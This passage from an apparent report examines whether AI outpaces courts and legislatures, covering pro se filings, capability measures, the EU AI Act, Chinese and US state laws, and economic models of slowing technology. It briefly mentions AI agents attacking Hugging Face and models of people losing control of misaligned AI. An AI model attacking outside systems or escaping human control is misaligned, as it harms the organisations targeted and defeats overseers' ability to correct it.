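- *Triage* sorts material so that experts see the most important first. Federal judges are urging courts to manage cases better instead of restricting access, according to Sherman, in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*.
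- *AI screening* lowers the cost of checking. In 2025, a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

AI screening works best for tasks like sorting comments, where a few mistakes do little harm. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, but they think people should keep deciding them, which limits how much time AI can save. More judges would help too, but Arbel calculated that moving all US spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent, and they would probably need to double it.

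More filings are also partly a gain. Many people with good claims used to give up because they could not afford a lawyer, and a court's queue may have been short only because these people never filed. Curl and colleagues describe how New York's rules on who may give legal advice hindered a charity that trained volunteers to help people sued over debts fill in a simple response form. AI could give similar help to almost anyone. If half of the people who now lose debt cases by default responded, state courts would have far more disputes to decide, and fewer people would have to pay debts they did not owe.

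## How fast AI and the law have moved

Whether AI has outrun the law depends heavily on how one measures the pace of each.

### Three measures of AI's pace

The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as much as its current tasks can measure. By METR's estimate, the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute used an 80 per cent success rate and found that the length doubled in a little over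 four months.

The tasks an AI system can complete are much shorter if it has to be reliable. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A court or a ministry can't accept work that is wrong half the time, so it should pay more attention to the length of task that AI can complete reliably.

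Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen steadily since 2024, by 14 or 15 points a year, whereas METR's figures for much the same systems keep doubling. The points have no natural unit, so the index can't show whether legislatures can keep up with a rise of 15 points a year.

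Firms' adoption of AI looks far slower. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. If METR's measure doubles every 89 days, it grows more than sixfold in that time.

These figures differ so much partly because they describe different stages. In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pairs benchmarks with new methods, surveys with early adoption, and economic indicators with the last stage, when organisations and laws adapt. On the day it comes out, a new model can double the length of task that AI can handle, but a firm still has to find a use for it. The share of firms using AI could also double only twice more, because it can't exceed 100 per cent, while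 the length of a task has no such limit. And the Census question doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI once a week from one that has rebuilt its business around it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's main law on AI took more than three years to pass, and some of its most important duties will not apply until more than six years after it was proposed.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
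| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | EU governments agree a position that covers general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own position, with duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties, in a package called the Digital Omnibus |
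| July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties begin, first for uses such as hiring and policing, then for AI built into regulated products |

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by what people used them for. A system that predicts whether someone will reoffend, for example, counted as high-risk. ChatGPT had no single intended use, so it did not fit. Tekla Emborg (*The EU's Pacing Problem*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and that negotiators were still arguing over the most capable models in the final weeks of talks.

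The EU's AI Act is the standard example of technology overtaking a law while legislators are still writing it. ChatGPT was less of a surprise than it seems, because Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, had circulated draft wording on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before its release. The proposal fitted badly because of both the direction and the speed of AI's development. Since its rules were organised by use, it would have had the same gap for general-purpose chatbots if they had arrived in 2032, although legislators would have had longer to fill it.

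Duties on general-purpose models began 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Over much of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the length of task that models could complete grew by a factor of 50 or 60, by METR's measure. That growth made the law late only where its rules depend on what models can do. A duty to document how a company trained its model works about as well for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, but a test for dangerous abilities may need rewriting.

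The delay to the high-risk duties has less to do with the speed of AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before most of these duties were due to begin. The Commission's main reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. Companies had also lobbied for more time. The legislature chose to postpone the duties, which prolonged the gap between AI and the law.

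The EU moved quickly on the Omnibus, amending its own law in about eight months and adding a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

### China and the American states

China regulated chatbots much sooner. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The draft had required companies to make sure everything their systems wrote was true. After public comments, the regulator asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy. It called the rules "interim" so it could change them later.

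In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as artificial companions. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents.

California's elected legislature was about as quick. A state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, the governor signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, more than six months before China's rules. The California law requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

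California also passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That law took effect on the same day. It could have come sooner, but the governor vetoed a broader bill that the legislature passed in 2024. New York's similar RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025, requires developers to register from November 2026, and takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News.

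Congress has done much less. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the two years to January 2025, few of which became law.

The quick rules in these examples are also narrow. California's companion law covers one kind of product in one state, while the AI Act covers uses of AI from toys to border control in 27 countries. The number of months each law took is therefore a poor measure of which legislature is faster, but it suggests that a legislature can keep up with some new products if it deals with them one at a time.

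### Does speed move power away from legislatures?

Rapid change may also affect who makes the rules. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) that such change favours the branches of government that can act without long debate.

Legislatures are slow by design, so that members who disagree have time to hear one another. *The Federalist*, the essays that defended the American constitution in the 1780s, held that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Amending the constitution is slower still, since as few as thirteen of the country's ninety-nine state legislative chambers can block an amendment. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt decided against seeking an amendment to secure his welfare programmes, and said the country could "no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags".

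When formally changing the law takes too long, Scheuerman expects courts and executives to make the change instead. Courts reinterpret old words to cover new situations. Presidents and ministers act alone, often by declaring an emergency. Both are faster, but fewer people have a say in the result. A legislature can also speed up, but then it gives up the careful debate that justified its authority. Its hurried, detailed provisions go out of date sooner and leave the law more cluttered.

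In his later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman counts courts among the slow institutions and argues that the executive gains power at the expense of both courts and legislatures. Companies can gain power too, because their terms of service apply until governments set rules.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa made a related argument in *Beschleunigung* (2005), published in English as *Social Acceleration*. Democracies need time to bring different interests together, but faster change in the economy and technology leaves them less time to decide each question. Rosa calls this problem "desynchronisation". Suppose a parliament needs three years to settle an issue. If the nature of the issue changes every ten years, the law fits for seven of them, but if it changes every two years, the law is out of date before it passes.

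Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, objects that speed has no general effect on a government's ability to steer. Governments can regulate some very fast investment decisions, yet they struggle with ageing populations and global warming, which develop over decades. He also points out that politicians can control the tempo, as when a mayor announces urgent action but consults widely before acting. Another political scientist, Kees van Kersbergen, complains in his research plan, *SLOMODEMO proposal*, that theories of social acceleration lack "causal and empirical precision".

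The recent laws on AI give Scheuerman some support. During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament itself proposed letting the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list without a new law. The final Act lets the Commission add uses only within the areas already listed. Much of the detail on general-purpose models is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The Omnibus also fits his warning about legislatures that hurry, since the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment. But the transfer of power to the Commission has limits. As Emborg explains, the Parliament or the member governments can block a change the Commission makes under such powers, and they can take the powers back.

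In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how President Trump's administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it needed no vote in Congress.

Speed may not be the reason that executives act in place of legislatures, however. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the procedures and opportunities to block decisions that the American government accumulated over decades. On their account, Congress was already weak when AI arrived, and unilateral action by the president looked like the only way to get anything done. China's example gives Scheuerman's argument little support either, because its agencies, though quick, had dominated rule-making long before chatbots.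 California's legislature kept its role and acted within a year, and the main delay to its safety law came from the governor, who should have been faster according to Scheuerman.

### AI as normal technology

The strongest objection to the idea of a growing gap is that institutions decide how fast they adopt a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast laboratories improve their models.

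They separate four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, use spreads through society, which may require new job descriptions, habits and laws. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in methods need not change society just as suddenly.

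AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because complex systems fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

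AI also has to learn many tasks in the real world, where practice is slow and costly. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because it could play against itself at great speed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

Even where safety matters less, people have to reorganise their work to benefit from a new technology. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed whom they hired and how they trained them.

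Surveys that count AI users can hide how little most of them use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, a faster initial uptake than the personal computer had. But most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a computer was expensive in the 1980s. AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

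If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the collapse that Vasconcelos and colleagues model can't easily happen. An institution's environment would change only as fast as institutions adopt the technology, so institutions couldn't fall very far behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust and the decline of the free press among the risks of AI, and call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. Their own evidence shows that the law is late even where the technology has hardly changed. The AI Act puts predictions of reoffending on its high-risk list, and most such predictions still use old statistical methods.

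### Where the limit fails

An institution controls how fast it adopts AI, but it has much less control over how fast everyone else does. The growth in lawsuits by people without lawyers suggests that outsiders' use of AI can burden a court even if the court uses no AI itself. Plaintiffs can adopt AI quickly because asking a chatbot to draft a complaint doesn't require redesigning a workplace or retraining staff.

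Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point for crime. In their later essay, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption to ...". They answer that society should strengthen its defences, for instance by helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software. But people who mean no harm, such as honest claimants and scientists who submit twice as many papers, don't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI either.

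Competition is the other weak point, because a newspaper that wants to spend five years learning to use AI carefully may lose its readers to one that starts right away. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old and that regulation ends them, citing examples such as meatpacking, mining and American steamboats. They also argue that carelessness can be bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

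This reply assumes that regulators act in time. Steamboats began running on the Mississippi in 1811, but Congress did not pass an effective law to prevent boiler explosions until 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case where competition weakened safety and regulators were slow. They explain that a car crash is easy to recognize, while harm to society from a news feed is very hard to prove. Damage to courts or public debate is probably also hard to prove.

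The adoption figures partly support each side. Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, nearly four in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they did not use AI. If the share that uses it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will take more than four and a half years to reach 50 per cent. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to change their own work.

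But the Census Bureau's figures cover firms, not tenants writing to a judge or neighbours objecting to a building plan. Most of the 700 million people who were using leading AI systems each week by early 2026 did not need an institution's permission. So AI can spread slowly inside institutions but quickly among the people who write to them. For a court, this may be more dangerous than fast adoption everywhere, because its workload grows before it has better tools to handle it.

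### Old law and the value of waiting

Some legal scholars think that delays in passing new statutes often do little harm, because older law already covers the new technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), argues that technological change causes legal problems only in particular ways. People may be unsure how a rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, a rule may have lost its purpose, or a new danger may need its own law. Most new devices cause none of these problems. Existing theft law, for example, covers stolen phones.

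Dickinson goes further and defends "doing less". He argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it tried to control it, and novels, comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm. General rules on fraud, contracts and injury continue to work. Laws aimed at a particular technology can also help the largest companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to check their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state because it could not afford to comply.

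American accident law is a serious problem for this view, because judges adapted the general law of negligence to industry case by case, as Dickinson recommends, and did so in favour of employers. Leaving new technology to the courts also gives judges more cases and the power that Scheuerman worried about.

Waiting can still be sensible because lawmakers learn in the meantime. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares a regulator to an investor who holds an option, the right to act later without an obligation to do so. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a permanent rule would cost society 60 a year but prevent harm worth 100 a year if the danger is real. Over ten years, acting now gains 400 if the danger is real and loses 600 if it isn't, an average loss of 100. If waiting a year reveals whether the technology is dangerous, the regulator can adopt the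 rule only if it is needed, for an average gain of 180 over the same ten years.

The result depends on how fast the legislature acts. If lawmakers need another five years to pass the rule after they learn the truth, waiting gains only 80. The result also depends on how hard mistakes are to undo. A regulator who acted now and could repeal a bad rule after one year would gain 170 on average, almost as much as waiting gains with a fast legislature. Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest for a legislature that can act quickly but can't easily reverse its decisions. The EU has so far been closer to the opposite, taking years to pass the AI Act and then postponing part of it within months.

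Past forecasts give good reason to doubt that lawmakers can foresee what they will need to regulate. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the next few years remarkably well, but its effects on society much less well. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which the guide says has not happened, and few expected that chatbots would harm some people by flattering them. A review in the legal journal Jotwell concludes that laws against catastrophic AI would, for now, aim at the wrong targets. However, the companion chatbot laws show that some harms become clear quickly, and lawmakers would have learned little that they needed to know by waiting longer.

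Regulators can also use existing law in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to powers to protect consumers and recall products. These tools work best when someone can identify a victim and a culprit, so they are much less useful if a thousand lawful claims together delay a court and no claimant has done anything wrong.

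### A late law or a damaged legislature

The AI Act was late for chatbots, and its high-risk duties will be later still. These delays do not mean that the EU's institutions have lost the ability to make law. They noticed a gap in the proposal, debated it in public and closed it. When the standards were not ready, they changed the timetable before the deadline.

Legislators learn whether a rule works by watching it in use, and they seem to have lost some of that chance by changing the timetable for the high-risk duties before anyone had experience of most of them. If they keep amending rules that have never applied, they will know no more about those rules in 2028 than they did in 2021.

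American federal agencies are a clearer case of lost capacity. Dickinson describes how courts, presidents and Congress added so many steps to making regulations that agencies began to avoid it. They now often publish informal guidance instead, which is quicker to issue but gives the public less say. Lawyers call this "ossification" and were already writing about it in 1992, so the pace of AI did not cause it. But it lowers an agency's adaptation rate, so rapid change in AI could do more harm than it would have done in 1960.

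Researchers would have to look beyond AI laws to find out whether AI is now damaging legislatures. A legislature that spends its time on hundreds of AI bills might hold fewer hearings on housing or pensions, lose experienced staff, or pass more laws that it soon has to correct. If those changes were largest where AI spread fastest, and eased when its spread slowed, the speed of that spread would be a likely cause.

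## Would slowing technology or speeding up institutions help?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what AI might do to the coming decade by imagining that the discoveries made from 1925 to 2025 had all come in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

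If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But if technology accelerated, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. One thought experiment illustrates this by imagining that a century's technology arrives on its real dates but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Their argument has four main premises:

- AI will soon be able to replace human researchers, and will then produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.
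- Human decision-making will speed up much less.
- Some of the decisions will be hard to reverse, so people can't rely on trial and error.
- Advice from AI will not fully make up for the lack of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is mainly an objection to the first premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this objection, since they expect slower progress wherever experiments take a long time, as in drug development. But much of their case concerns how fast AI could invent things, and courts have to deal only with what people use. The worry is common among people close to the technology. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the fear of AI outpacing people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 of 25 interviews, most of them with people at universities and AI companies. These are opinions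 about the future, though, and don't measure how fast institutions can adapt.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the second premise with the Cuban missile crisis, which lasts 31 hours in the compressed century instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. However, faster invention would not have shortened the crisis like this, because its length depended on how fast ships sailed and how long the two governments were willing to wait.

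Faster invention would have left less time *between* crises. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If technology had moved ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their usual pace, those 23 years would have brought 230 years' worth of inventions. The shorter time between crises is a stronger reason to worry, and it applies even if no single decision is rushed.

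On the fourth premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will close, before the advisers are available. For example, countries may agree to share power while none knows who will end up with the most advanced AI, but the country that gets it will have little reason to agree afterwards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for rapid progress, but they do not claim that it would be worse than slow progress. Deciding whether to slow down requires comparing the dangers at different speeds.

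### Risk over time and risk per step

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between two kinds of risk. *State risk* builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. *Step risk* comes from making a change, such as switching on a new kind of AI system. Someone wading across a cold river faces similar risks, because he loses heat every minute and may slip each time he moves his foot. If he hurries, he loses less heat but is more likely to slip.

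Slowing down lengthens people's exposure to state risk. It also does nothing about step risk if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Slowing down can therefore reduce risk only if steps are safer when people take them slowly, for instance because institutions have time to prepare.

A simple formula combines the two:

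total risk = sT + k/T

*T* is the number of years a transition takes, *s* is the state risk per year, and *k* sets how much danger haste adds. With the invented values s = 0.2 per cent a year and k = 0.2, the results are:

| Length of transition | State risk | Risk from haste | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 5 years | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 years | 2% | 2% | 4% |
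| 20 years | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 50 years | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |

The safest transition takes ten years, so a society heading for a two-year transition should slow down and one heading for a fifty-year transition should speed up, even though both face the same dangers. Much of the disagreement about pace could come from different guesses about *s* and *k*, which nobody has measured for AI.

### Why faster growth might be safer

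*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best-developed argument for faster technological growth. It covers existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or do comparable permanent harm. In its simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If people have to pass through a stage where that risk is 0.5 per cent a year, and the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If growth is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance is about 10 per cent. Stopping partway through would be the worst choice, since a catastrophe would then happen sooner or later.

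This works only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic because richer societies give up more consumption for safety, since an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their numerical example, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden jump of ten years' worth of growth raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

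They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous, and it closely resembles the pacing problem. Suppose safeguards improve with the calendar and faster technology does nothing to hurry them. Let the yearly risk be

A(t) ÷ (1 + t)²

where A(t) is the danger from technology after *t* years and the division by (1 + t)² represents the safeguards. After 99 years, the safeguards have cut the risk by a factor of 10,000. If the danger grows as the square root of 1 + t, it has risen only tenfold, so the yearly risk is a thousandth of what it was at the start. If the danger grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, it has risen a thousandfold, and the yearly risk is still a tenth of what it was. The total risk is limited in the slow case. In the fast case it adds up without limit, and catastrophe becomes certain.

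The result depends heavily on whether safeguards keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic conclusion assumes a planner who adjusts policy as well as possible at every moment. In their slides for a 2025 conference, they say that acceleration would probably lower risk or leave it unchanged "if optimally regulated".

When danger comes from developing new technology, the effect of speed is less clear. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger, people face twice the danger for half as long, so the total stays the same. If doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because simultaneous experiments can interfere with one another, the total doubles. The term k/T describes this second case. In the later version of their paper (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and "may easily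 be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the best speed can have an upper limit when simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than separate ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is good evidence against a permanent halt, but weaker evidence against slowing one technology for a few years, because its main result is about speeding up everything together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. They say that encouraging vaccines and discouraging work that makes viruses easier to engineer may well do more good than changing the overall pace.

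*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates what Bostrom calls "differential technological development" as changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, giving a court its screening tools two years earlier might help more than delaying every AI system by one year.

### Waiting to learn

Going slowly also gives people a chance to discover a technology's harms while they can still stop using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Some industries that switch can't switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if teachers discover that students learn less.

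In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Suppose regulators start with a 50 per cent belief that the technology is harmful, and a harmful technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, their belief falls to about 26 per cent, and after twenty to about 11 per cent. The best policy in the model is to introduce the technology first in the industries where harm would be smallest and extend it to others as the belief falls.

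In one economic model, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly, at least after an initial period, because a more capable technology does more damage when misused. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future. Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set for each industry would correct this, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries would help.

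Acemoglu and Lensman's result is about the speed of adoption, so it does not require anyone to slow research. It also depends on assuming that regulators learn equally fast however many industries use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn from use. Under that assumption, faster adoption reveals harms sooner, and the case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in the journal Economic Policy, explains Gans's doubt that tests before release could reveal harms such as the costs of misinformation.

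Lawsuits by people without lawyers support Gans's assumption. Researchers could not have found out in a laboratory how many tenants would sue once a chatbot could write their claims. But reversing course would be hard, because tenants would still know that chatbots can write claims. A trial in a few courts would let researchers learn from use without exposing the whole court system.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might let a company serve up to one million people this year. Next year it might raise the cap to three million if nothing has gone wrong, or keep it at one million if trouble has appeared.

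A cap is suitable when the company knows more than the regulator and is more willing to gamble. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably seen something worrying, and its caution protects everyone else. If it wants to go faster, the cap holds it to the pace the regulator would have chosen with the information available. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns. They also show that, when a technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

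The proof assumes that the company can't scale the technology back down and that the regulator can observe and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

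### Regulators who never get worse

None of these economic models include the effect in dispute, which is that faster technological change could make regulators less competent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner finds the best policy immediately, however fast technology advances. Acemoglu and Lensman's regulators update their beliefs correctly however quickly the technology improves. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator's information can only grow.

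A real regulator can lose knowledge when experienced staff leave for AI companies or when its tests of last year's systems reveal little about this year's. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that slower scaling gives people time to build institutions, but they set this aside to concentrate on learning. They suggest adding it by letting the technology become safe over time and making this harder at larger scales. The difficulty would still depend on how far the technology has spread, rather than how fast it spread.

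In the invented formula, a four-year transition has a total risk of 5.8 per cent, with 0.8 points from state risk and 5 from haste. Suppose that any transition shorter than five years drives out so many experienced officials that *k* doubles. The total risk of the four-year transition then rises to 10.8 per cent. A regulator who ignored this effect would underestimate the total risk by almost half.

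But the effect could go the other way. American regulators added a safeguard within five weeks of the flash crash of 2010, and they might not have acted after a slow series of small accidents. If a visible emergency makes officials learn faster, *k* falls as the pace rises, up to a point. The models of rate-induced tipping allow institutions to fail above a critical rate, but they don't include a planner who weighs that danger against the benefits of speed. Until someone combines the two approaches and measures the effect, economic theory can't establish whether slowing technology would protect institutions.

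### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, but neither pledge sets a pace for progress. According to Gan's summary, Amodei argues that slower progress could provide an extra year or two for work on making AI systems safe, understanding how they function, and testing them.

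The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put forward more specific options in 2026. Gan lists four:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- Companies do their AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
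- No company may create more than a set risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, for example 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The last option limits risk less than it seems to. A company that stays at the ceiling of 1 per cent a month has about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months, and about 26 per cent over 30. If it slows down to stay under the ceiling, it is also exposed to the risk for longer.

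Gan uses his own model to test whether a company could stay under such a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In his main scenario, the most capable AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so getting down to the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both limits. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results are not a forecast.

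In Gan's model, the catastrophe is people losing control of misaligned AI, and the extra time is for research to prevent that. Such a pause could succeed completely without helping courts, because judges need more clerks, better rules and time to try them out, which AI safety research doesn't provide.

Some of the options could add to the court's work. If a company stops improving its models and gives all its computing power to customers, more people can use its existing models. Lawsuits by people without lawyers rose because of systems already on sale, so pausing the development of more advanced models would not have stopped the increase. But a pause would have prevented further surprises, and a court can adapt more easily to a tool that stays the same for two years.

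By contrast, taking computing power from customers to pay for safety research could slow AI's spread through society. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that this can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in his main scenario, without delaying any advance in AI's abilities. He counts the services that customers lose only as a drawback, but an overloaded planning office would benefit from receiving fewer AI-written objections. Two policies meant to make AI safer can therefore have opposite effects on institutions.

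Other people want to slow technology for society's sake. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV called for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". They also quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines were changing, not any existing machine. Neither man specifies in the quoted passages how much slower would be enough. To judge that for an institution, one would have to know how long it needs and what it would do with the time.

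### The case against slowing down

Slowing technology leads to deaths if it delays medical treatments. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. In his preferred estimate, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, faster science is worthwhile unless it causes extra deaths each year equal to about 0.15 per cent of the population, or some 12 million people today.

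The forecasts Clancy considers most reliable are well below that figure. But when he includes human extinction, the answer depends on which forecasters one believes. In a forecasting tournament, specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as those of "superforecasters", people with a good record of short-term prediction. With the specialists' numbers, faster science is a bad bet in one version of his model if the long-term future is worth more than a hundred years of present-day welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. His estimates concern science and engineered viruses, so they do not show how much benefit we would lose by slowing AI, but they do show that waiting until we are sure can mean giving up large benefits.

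People who dislike risk may refuse to gamble with extinction for greater wealth, but might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter that favours faster progress, attributes this finding to the economist Charles Jones.

Clancy also discusses von Neumann, who doubted in 1955 that anyone could hold back only the harmful parts of technology. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and that even military secrecy works for perhaps only five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to change everything. For institutions, five years would often make a real difference, since it is about half the time the American states took to adopt workmen's compensation once they had started.

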